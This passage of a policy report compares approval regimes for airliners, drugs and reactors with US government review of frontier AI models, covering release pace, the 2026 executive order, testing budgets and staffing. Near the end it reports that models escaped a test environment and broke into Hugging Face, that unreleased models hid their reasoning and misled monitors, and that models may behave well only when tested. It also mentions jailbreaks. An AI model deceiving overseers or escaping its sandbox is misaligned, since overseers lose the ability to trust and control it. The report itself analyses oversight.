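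The FAA has no legal deadline for its decision, but manufacturers face a time limit. An application for an airliner lapses after five years, and a company that needs longer may have to meet any safety standards introduced in the meantime. Boeing first applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and received approval in March 2017.

Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing had designed the system to act on a single sensor and had left it out of the pilots' manual.

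After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, the company's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee also found conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing that MCAS might activate repeatedly but did not pass them on to the agency, and Boeing did not change the design enough, Business Jet Traveler reported. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development without making sure that the responsible FAA officials understood the change.

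Delegation can fail even if nobody sets out to deceive the regulator. When an agency delegates a check to a company, it depends on the company's employees to recognise and report problems. Those employees answer to managers who want the plane finished on time, and the committee found that production pressure at Boeing had put safety at risk.

Delegation was not the only cause, though. The 737 MAX met the FAA's rules, and the House committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told Good Morning America that the problem was its being "compliant and not safe". FAA engineers who checked every item against the same rules might also have passed it, especially if Boeing had given them the same incomplete information. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House report. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the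 FAA should keep it, with improvements.

In December 2020 Congress also kept the system but reformed it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve each of the company's representatives directly and appoint safety advisers to stay in contact with them. Managers who pressure the representatives can face civil penalties, according to Business Traveler's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. Manufacturers must set up formal safety management systems and analyse how design changes affect the whole aircraft. Congress also authorised more than $75 million for FAA engineers and other technical staff, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*.

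The act also ordered an expert review of how the makers of large airliners use their delegated powers. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024 and found that the company's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities to interfere with its members, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. New rules can limit such pressure but cannot remove it while the company employs the reviewers.

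The FAA has been stricter since the crashes, and certification has become slower. At the end of 2025 Boeing was still waiting for approval of two more versions of the 737 MAX, both launched by 2017, partly because it had to redesign an engine de-icing system that could overheat. The FAA still delegates some of its work, however. In 2019 it took over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX from Boeing's staff, but in September 2025 it began to hand some of those inspections back.

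### What separated faster reviews from slower ones

The table adds the FDA's drug program for comparison.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Clock | Recent times |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, new drugs | Companies pay about three quarters | Goals of 10 or 6 months, usually after a 60-day check | Median of 12 months for standard drugs, 8 for priority |
| NRC, reactors | Industry pays about 84 per cent | 18 months for new reactors, under the 2025 order | 22 months for TerraPower's construction permit |
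| EPA, new chemicals | Mostly taxpayers | 90 days, or 180 with an extension | About nine in ten open cases past 90 days |
| Notified bodies, devices | Each manufacturer pays the body it chooses | None until 2026, now about 260 days in all | Usually 13 to 18 months |
| FAA, airliners | Taxpayers pay the FAA, and the manufacturer pays its own representatives | None for the FAA, but applications lapse after five years | About five years for the 737 MAX |

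Reviews became faster where agencies had many reviewers relative to their workload. The FDA hired many more drug reviewers as its deadlines took effect. The NRC decided on TerraPower's permit early, while it had few other new reactors to consider. By contrast, the EPA's workload grew about fivefold without a matching increase in staff, and Europe introduced tougher checks with only 18 approved bodies to carry them out.

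Who pays for review matters less than one might expect. European manufacturers pay the full price of certification and would pay more to finish sooner, yet the number of certificates issued fell in 2025. Even with new money, it takes years to build up a qualified review staff, and in Europe a new certification firm also needs official permission before it can start. The FDA had an easier task in 1992 because it could expand an existing review staff.

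Penalties for lateness have not helped much either. The EPA must refund its fee if it misses a deadline through its own fault, yet most of its open cases are late, while the FDA refunds nothing and is rarely late. The agencies differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove that penalties are useless, but a penalty cannot make up for a shortage of reviewers.

The default rule for when time runs out also matters. Before 2016, an overworked EPA let chemicals through without a proper review, and since then it has kept companies waiting. Europe let devices with old certificates stay on sale. When there are too few reviewers, either companies cannot sell their products or people are exposed to products that nobody has checked properly, depending on the default rule.

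Delegation avoids the shortage by using the industry's own experts. None of the 737 MAX investigations measured how much time delegation saved, so its benefit is harder to judge than its risks.

The NRC's fee caps will be a better test of whether financial pressure can speed up an agency that is losing staff. They apply to applications accepted from October 2026, so the first 18-month deadlines will fall in April 2028.

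## How often do frontier AI models appear, and what review do they get now?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together released a major AI model about every three weeks from early 2025 to mid-2026. No US agency has to approve a model before it goes on sale. Since June 2026 the government has invited developers to give it up to 30 days of early access, but they can refuse, and by mid-October the government had not published the rules. In June it also used other powers to force one model off the market for 18 days, without publicly explaining why.

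### The release record

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it comes out. The table lists the main ones from three American developers up to mid-June 2026, leaving out most of their smaller and cheaper versions. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI's list of models. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
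|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 February) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first preview (25 March) |
| April–June 2025 | o3 (16 April), o3-pro (10 June) | Claude Opus 4 (22 May) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, new version (5 June) |
| July–September 2025 | GPT-5 (7 August) | Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) | None |
| October–December 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (7 October), GPT-5.1 (13 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) |
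| January–March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February), GPT-5.4 (5 March) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) |
| April to mid-June 2026 | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April), Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May), Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) |

That makes 24 releases in 470 days, often close together. All three companies released a flagship between 13 and 24 November 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day in February 2026.

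Other developers add to the count. At least nine companies released a model in April 2026, including four Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai). Several of the Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download and run the model, and nobody can recall it. The table ends before the releases of GPT-5.6 on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra at the start of September.

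Epoch also measures how long the top model keeps its lead. It combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models led the index from then until June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Of those models, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

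The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times, but some of those changes were between models from the same company. For example, GPT-5 lost the top place to GPT-5 Pro after 61 days. The count is therefore a better measure of how quickly the best model is surpassed than of how often one company overtakes another.

Some of the changes in leader are also uncertain because the scores are so close. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, each with an error range of about 158 to 170. Epoch counts GPT-5.5 Pro as the leader, though the data don't clearly show which model is better. Epoch says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only clear differences.

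### Updates without a launch, and launches that waited

Counting new names understates how often models change, because developers also update models without renaming them. Epoch lists separate versions of GPT-4o from November 2024, January 2025 and March 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o again on 25 April 2025, and the new version was so flattering and agreeable that the company began to withdraw it three days later. GPT-4o had been on sale for almost a year by then, so a review that covered only new models would have missed the fault. The FDA deals with the same problem by reviewing supplements, which are applications to change an approved product.

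A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. Epoch tests some models with different amounts of reasoning and lists each setting separately. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that performance increasingly depends on the software around a model. Testers have to try different set-ups to find out the most a model can do, and a customer may later find a better one.

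Developers sometimes choose to delay or limit a model's release. OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model in the summer of 2025, the second time to run more safety tests, and released it on 5 August. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. In both cases the company alone decided what to test and how long to wait.

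### The order of 2 June 2026

The US government was largely unprepared for the release of Mythos, according to IFP. Within days the White House set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, still did not have access to the model.

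One White House adviser said models should be proven safe before release, as the FDA requires for drugs. An early draft of an executive order went partway, requiring a 90-day review before release and giving the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. AI companies objected that this would slow them down while their Chinese rivals faced no such rule. President Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, saying the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", and signed a much weaker one twelve days later.

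The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a voluntary process. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides by testing the model's hacking ability against a classified threshold. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

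The order sets 30 days as the maximum review period, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Officials could therefore have longer to study a model before its general release than most news reports imply.

The order covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order does not give the government any power to refuse a model, whatever the reviewers find, and it rules out using this process to create a licence or any other requirement for permission to release one. Under the order, a developer can still release a model on the day it chooses.

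The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work. It warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract hackers.

### A secret threshold and an unpublished framework

There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since developers could train their models on published questions and foreign governments would learn what American officials fear most. But the threshold is also secret, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. The usual public consultation on federal standards does not apply. The FDA, by contrast, told Covid-19 vaccine developers its standard before they applied.

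The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already work with the agencies on classified projects and do not depend on AI developers for funding. The federation accepts that this would take extra time. It also wants published criteria for trusted partners, because early access to the best models could be valuable to a company and the order does not specify who qualifies.

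The agencies had until 1 August to write the detailed framework for these reviews. They finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would begin to use it. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework on 4 August with a wider group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

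The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell from the order alone which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain because its own institute depends on developers for access. Review was still voluntary in mid-November, though two members of Congress had introduced a bill to make it mandatory (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

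At least three models have had some government attention before release. Officials worked with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 ahead of its July release, and Google gave them its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that same month. Both happened before the framework was ready. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". The review's findings are not public.

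Neither the government nor the developers have to publish results, or even disclose that a review took place. Outsiders therefore cannot count the reviews, compare how long they took or check whether any of them led a developer to change a model. AI has no equivalent of the FDA's yearly reports on whether it met its goal dates.

Agencies publish some of their conclusions. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a statement about discoveries by American AI companies that weaken some current cryptography. After assessing the discoveries with the companies, the agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. They did not name the affected systems, so outside experts have little to check.

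### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. On 12 June the government issued an export-control directive against the model. The directive effectively suspended access worldwide, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026). Forlini reports that the government took Mythos 5, a related model, off the market in the same way.

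Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company that cannot check each user's nationality can therefore comply only by switching the model off for everybody, which is probably why Americans lost access too.

The directive came after another company found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. It did not result from a systematic review. The *Wall Street Journal* traced the decision to talks between Amazon's chief executive and the government.

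The directive was consistent with the order, because the order's ban on mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, and the government's export powers come from other laws. But developers now knew that officials could stop a model after release, even if the company had cooperated with every voluntary review.

A jailbreak alone is a weak reason to single out one model. The UK's AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful requests in every system it had tested. The damage a user could do once past the safeguards matters more. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such directive. Epoch's general scores for the two companies' best models that month were almost identical, though these scores do not measure hacking skill.

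Sexton also asks whether the administration was inclined to punish Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Department of War. The unequal treatment is consistent with that motive but does not prove it. Officials may never have received a comparable report about GPT-5.5, or the Fable 5 jailbreak may have been unusually easy to use.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, a long time in a market where the top model typically holds its place for seven weeks. According to Forlini, officials first worked with Anthropic to strengthen the model's security. But the administration did not explain its decision or describe the changes. The public still does not know which ability worried officials, what standard the repaired model had to meet, or why other companies' models stayed on sale. Anthropic may have learned more in private, as a drug company does from a complete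 response letter.

### The American testing centre

A small unit of the Commerce Department has more experience testing frontier models than any other civilian body. The government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026, after Trump began to call AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The unit can test models but has no power to approve or refuse them.

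The centre's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the developers. The first, with OpenAI and Anthropic, promised access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also had models tested before release, according to The Next Web. The centre used to publish some of its findings. In September 2025, for example, it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far easier to hijack with malicious instructions than American ones.

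The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI models perform, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. In August members of Congress began to ask why. The centre has still issued general advice. In October it published ten recommended practices with the NSA and CISA for handling AI agents that take serious actions nobody told them to take, as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

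The centre has also lost two leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been acting director since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

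Published figures for its budget differ, though they mostly describe the same money. The centre receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, and has $15 million, according to IFP. IFP adds a separate $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which comes to about $5 million a year:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

The higher figure is therefore what the centre could spend in 2026, and the lower one is what it can expect once the loan runs out. Before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, the White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027.

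IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything that the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, assigns to it. Four main jobs account for $52 million of this:

| Work | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
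| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |

The rest pays for managers, support staff, contractors and computing. IFP also describes a minimal $26 million centre that would run basic tests on new models but have little capacity to work with industry or other governments.

IFP's method also gives a rough idea of how many people each budget can support. It puts the full cost of one employee at about $350,000, adds 10 per cent for other overheads, and then adds 18 per cent of that sum for contractors and computing:

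$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $454,000 per person

At that rate, $10 million would support about 22 people, $15 million about 33 and $84 million about 185. These are estimates, not actual staff counts. The centre could employ more people by paying them less, but it competes for them with companies that pay far more.

IFP campaigns for a larger centre, and its list includes work unrelated to reviewing new models, such as hackathons and international standards. Sexton wants even more, at least $100 million. But even the White House requested nearly twice the current budget, so the claim that the centre is underfunded does not depend on IFP's figures.

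The United States could also spend more on reviews than the centre's budget, because the June order gives the main decision to the NSA, a far larger agency with a classified budget. Nobody outside the government can tell how many NSA staff test AI models.

### The British institute and the time testers get

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work with about eight times the American centre's budget, according to the Associated Press. That implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year. The institute employs more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It cannot block a release either, and it relies on developers to give it access.

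The United States spends far less on public testing than Britain does, although it is home to most of the leading developers. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million on testing if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That figure is hard to reproduce. American federal spending, at about $7 trillion, is roughly four times total British public spending, so Britain's $80 million scales up to about $330 million. IFP may have counted the British budget differently.

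More money does not help much if a developer gives testers only a few days. Few figures have been published on how long testers get. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that one tester of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, while OpenAI was giving some testers of o3 less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, said it tested o3 before release "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, so the model may have been more capable than METR found.

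These accounts cover only a few testers of two OpenAI models, so they cannot establish an industry trend. They also do not cover government reviewers, and the public accounts of the GPT-5.6 and Astra reviews do not include how long those reviews took.

Testers may also need more time as developers improve their safeguards. Experts at the British institute took about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that unlocked help with biological weapons in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later.

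## Could any approval body keep pace with frontier AI?

An approval body with one or two hundred reviewers could probably review the leading American models as fast as companies release them if each review took one to three months. A twelve-month review, like those for drugs, would leave the public using models that developers had long since surpassed. Finding the staff would be easier than ensuring safety. Tests can show within weeks that a model is dangerous, but no existing test can show that it is safe, and some of the danger arises before release.

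### Reviews in hand and the staff to do them

A typical model leads the Epoch Capabilities Index for about seven weeks, so about seven models would hold the lead in turn during a twelve-month review. A 30-day review would take up about 60 per cent of a typical model's time in the lead.

An agency with slow reviews could still keep up with the number of new models. If 20 models arrive each year and the agency decides on 20, no backlog forms, however long each decision takes. But if each review takes a year, every new model will reach the public a year late. Adding reviewers can prevent a backlog, but the public will still lag behind developers by the length of a review.

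By Little's law, the average number of reviews under way equals the number of releases a year multiplied by the length of each review in years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 24 major models in 470 days, or about 19 a year, so the table uses 20 as its low figure. The high figure of 60 allows for other developers, smaller versions and large updates. Staff numbers are based on ten people working full-time on each model from submission to decision. With 20 releases a year and 30-day reviews, an average of 1.6 reviews would be under way (20 × 30/365), requiring 16 people.

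| Clock | Reviews in hand, 20 releases a year | Reviewers | Reviews in hand, 60 releases a year | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.6 | 16 | 4.9 | 49 |
| 90 days | 4.9 | 49 | 14.8 | 148 |
| 12 months | 20 | 200 | 60 | 600 |

IFP's estimates imply a cost of about $454,000 per person per year. At that rate, the smallest of these offices would cost about $7.5 million a year and the largest about $270 million. CAISI, the American testing centre, could pay for the smallest from its present budget if it did nothing else. The largest would cost about 15 per cent of what the FDA spends on drug review.

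The figure of ten people is an assumption, and the real number could be quite different. Ten people working for 90 days is about 2.5 person-years. The UK's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models in roughly its first two years, with a technical staff that grew past 100. That is at most about seven person-years per model, and the true figure must be lower because the staff also do research.

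Long reviews appear to need more staff in the table because it assumes that all ten people stay on a model until the deadline. If every review instead takes about 2.5 person-years of work, whatever the deadline, an office with 20 releases a year needs 49 people to do the work, plus spare capacity for busy months. In the simplest queue, with A arrivals a year and capacity for C reviews a year, the share of reviews that overrun a limit of t years is e^(−(C − A)t). To finish 90 per cent on time, which is the FDA's own target, (C − A)t must be about 2.3.

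| Clock | Capacity needed, reviews a year | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 48 | 118 |
| 90 days | 29 | 72 |
| 12 months | 22 | 55 |

On this assumption, an agency needs more staff to meet a short deadline than a long one. With a 30-day deadline, reviewers would have a model under review less than half the time and could spend the rest improving their tests.

The truth probably lies between the two tables. FDA reviewers used most of the two extra months that Congress gave them in 2012, so some work expands to fill the time allowed. The second table also assumes that the whole office can work on one review at once, which is too optimistic for a short deadline because some tests must follow others. Launches also come in clusters. In November 2025, an office with a 30-day deadline would have had three flagship models to review at the same time.

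### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations assume that everyone knows what counts as one product, that a review can establish whether the product is safe, and that the product does no harm before release. Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines, doubts that any of these assumptions holds for frontier AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares the conditions that make drug approval workable with those in frontier AI.

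A drug company sells the same molecule it tested, but a frontier model can change after its release, when customers train it further or connect it to other software. A new model may also be nearly identical to an old one, so a rule has to define which differences make it new. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients who take one molecule, but reports of harm from one version of a model may not apply to the next version, or to the same version with different tools.

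The harms of drugs are also better understood. Reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and how often to expect it. Carpenter and Ezell describe two kinds of deep uncertainty about AI, one in which people can list the possible harms but cannot put probabilities on them, and another in which they cannot even list the harms. They compare AI testing with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also warn that a regulator should not impose the strictest possible rule merely because somebody can imagine a terrible outcome.

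A third difference is that the risks can spread beyond the user. A patient who takes a dangerous painkiller mostly endangers himself, and his doctor can weigh that risk against the benefit to him. Someone who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers harms people who never agreed to use the model. Such harm can come from a country with looser rules, so American approval of AI models would protect Americans less than FDA approval of drugs does. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter much more for AI than for medicine.

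Premarket review can also come too late. A drug that fails in trials usually sits on a shelf and hurts nobody, but thieves could steal an unreleased AI model, or it could cause damage during testing. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that OpenAI admitted two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A review at the point of sale would not have prevented that.

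Finally, a regulator must know that a product exists. A company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and insurers seldom pay for an unapproved one, which makes secret sales difficult. No comparable system covers AI, though the largest training runs need so much computing power that the owners of data centres could detect and report them. Enforcement would be harder if cheaper methods let many small companies catch up with the few rich ones that now dominate the field.

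Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation by two powers that support each other, a requirement to test and a veto that depends on the results. The veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would and to use the regulator's preferred methods. Companies with new products on the way also have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. Most of the cost comes from the tests, so an AI agency that decided quickly could still be expensive for developers. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, nor do they list features of the FDA that an AI agency should copy.

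Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learn from them. Drug regulation developed this way. The 1906 law let the government act only against drugs already on sale. Congress required a safety review in 1938, and from 1962 companies also had to prove that their drugs worked. Deadly scandals prompted much of that progress. Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning from experience is a poor strategy if the first disaster could be hard to recover from.

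The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws more favourable lessons, though it neither supports nor opposes a new agency. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, met with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. It argues that the FDA's power comes mainly from controlling which products can enter the market, because a company that cannot sell anything has a strong reason to cooperate. The agency's record is much weaker after a drug goes on sale. Fines are a poor substitute for control over market entry, since large technology companies can treat them as a cost of doing business.

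The institute also values the information that approval produces. Drug companies study their products thoroughly because the FDA demands evidence, and doctors and researchers then use the results. AI developers have less reason to publish what they know. The institute wants regulators to require evidence that an AI system works, as well as that it is safe, because nobody can weigh risks against unmeasured benefits.

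The AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods suit a specific use of AI, such as software that reads X-rays, better than a general-purpose model. Reviewers can define success for reading X-rays, but they cannot foresee everything people will do with a general model. The institute would at least require clear documentation of the underlying models, including their training data.

That division works well for errors in medicine, hiring or lending, but badly for the dangers that led the government to begin reviewing frontier models, because nobody applies for permission to use a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. For those dangers, the agency has to examine the model or its developer.

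### What tests can establish in weeks

AI tests, unlike clinical trials, don't require waiting for patients to get better or worse. Testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and read the results the same day. A review that takes weeks is therefore feasible for AI, while a drug trial that short usually is not.

Testing can quickly show that a model has an ability, for example if it breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more attempts. The time that developers allow testers therefore matters a great deal.

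Rare failures are harder still to rule out. Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and it never does anything harmful. If its true rate of harmful acts were 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5 per cent, so the tests can rule out only rates higher than that. A model that did ten million tasks a day could still do harm up to 3,000 times daily. Drug trials have the same limit, but a drug's sales usually build up over years, during which the FDA can watch for trouble, whereas a popular model can reach millions of people in its first week.

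This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, which may be false. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach models to behave well only during tests. According to IBTimes UK, Axios reported in November 2026, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources, that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given their human monitors misleading explanations. Such reports do not show how common the behaviour is. The same month, Anthropic researchers argued that tests based on single questions can miss how a model behaves over a long conversation, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

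Regulators could respond by asking for arguments as well as scores. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them. A developer might assume, for example, that testers tried hard enough to find what the model could do, and that the model did not recognise the test. A regulator can judge such claims more easily than it can repeat every experiment. But judging them takes expertise, and experts may disagree for longer than a few weeks.

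The FDA faces a small version of this problem with medical devices that use generative AI. Its device centre thinks that testing every possible input is impractical, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The centre is considering an approach modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first pass tests of medical knowledge, safety and communication, and its maker would then confirm that it works in realistic conditions. The analogy is useful but incomplete, because a fault in a widely used model appears everywhere at once, not just among one doctor's patients.

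The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, lists whether a release can be reversed among the factors that affect the timing of tests. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers if a fault appears, so a short review of that model carries less risk than one of a model with public weights.

A 30-day review is easiest to defend when it is limited to one narrow question, such as whether a model's hacking ability exceeds a set level. The June order takes that approach. Even if the review is inconclusive, the order's trusted partners gain time to repair their systems. A review of biological risks offers no such quick benefit, because human vulnerability to disease can't be patched like software.

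### Reviewing fewer models

An agency can shorten the queue by reviewing only models above some threshold. The AI Security Institute already concentrates on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. It identifies them partly by how much computing power the developer used in training, which it admits is an imperfect guide.

Seventeen models led Epoch's index in the 28 months to June 2026, or about seven a year. If the agency reviewed only those, with a 90-day deadline, it would have about two reviews under way at a time and need 18 people, compared with 148 people for 60 releases. In practice it would need to review more models, because nobody knows before testing which one will take the lead.

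Dangerous models can fall below the threshold, because a model can be excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else. The agency would also face a difficult choice between a threshold that moves with the best model and one that stays at a fixed level of ability. If the threshold moves, the first model that can help to make a weapon gets a review, but an equally capable model a year later may not, because better ones have appeared. If it is fixed, every such model gets a review, so the queue grows as ordinary models improve. The fixed threshold is safer, but it gives up much of the reduction in workload that the threshold was meant to provide.

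A threshold based on size has other gaps. The Biden administration's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations, which the AI Now Institute criticised for excluding every system then in operation. Anthropic's June 2026 framework adds a financial test. It would cover only companies that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would spare small companies the paperwork, but it would also miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

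An agency can also reduce the number of reviews by approving later changes in advance. The FDA does this for medical devices that use AI, under a power Congress gave it in 2022, and it has published final guidance on such planned changes, as The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) notes. With its original application, the company submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Anything outside the plan may need a new review.

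Suppose 40 of 60 yearly AI releases were updates covered by a plan. With a 90-day deadline and ten people per review, the agency would need 49 reviewers instead of 148, plus some staff to check that companies followed their plans.

The method suits a device better than a general-purpose model. A program that finds strokes on brain scans has one purpose, so a plan can require that no update makes it less accurate. A general-purpose model has no single measure of success. Developers also do not know in advance what a new model will be able to do, as *Declare and Justify* points out, so they cannot describe all the changes they will make. And a plan catches only the faults it tests for. It would have had to include a test for flattery to stop the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025.

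A workable plan for AI might set limits instead of describing changes. The agency could let a developer update a model freely as long as its scores for hacking and biological knowledge stayed below agreed levels and its safeguards did not weaken. A score above the limit would trigger a full review. The developer would run most of these tests and could choose settings that kept its scores low, so the agency would have to repeat some tests without warning.

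### Watching the developer

An agency could also start its review before a model is finished, by placing its own evaluators inside the developer during training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at each operating power plant. The case for doing this with AI has grown stronger because risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself", according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute wants to help industry develop better practices and is not asking for mandatory rules.

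With embedded evaluators, staffing depends on the number of developers instead of the number of releases. Ten evaluators at each of eight companies would total 80, whether the companies released 20 models or 60. Embedding could also shorten the public's wait. If a review takes 90 days and evaluators can do 60 days of that work during training, the review delays release by only 30 days. As with the FDA's early reading of cancer trials, the time saved depends on which tests can start early. A model keeps changing until training ends, so evaluators must repeat the most important tests on the final version.

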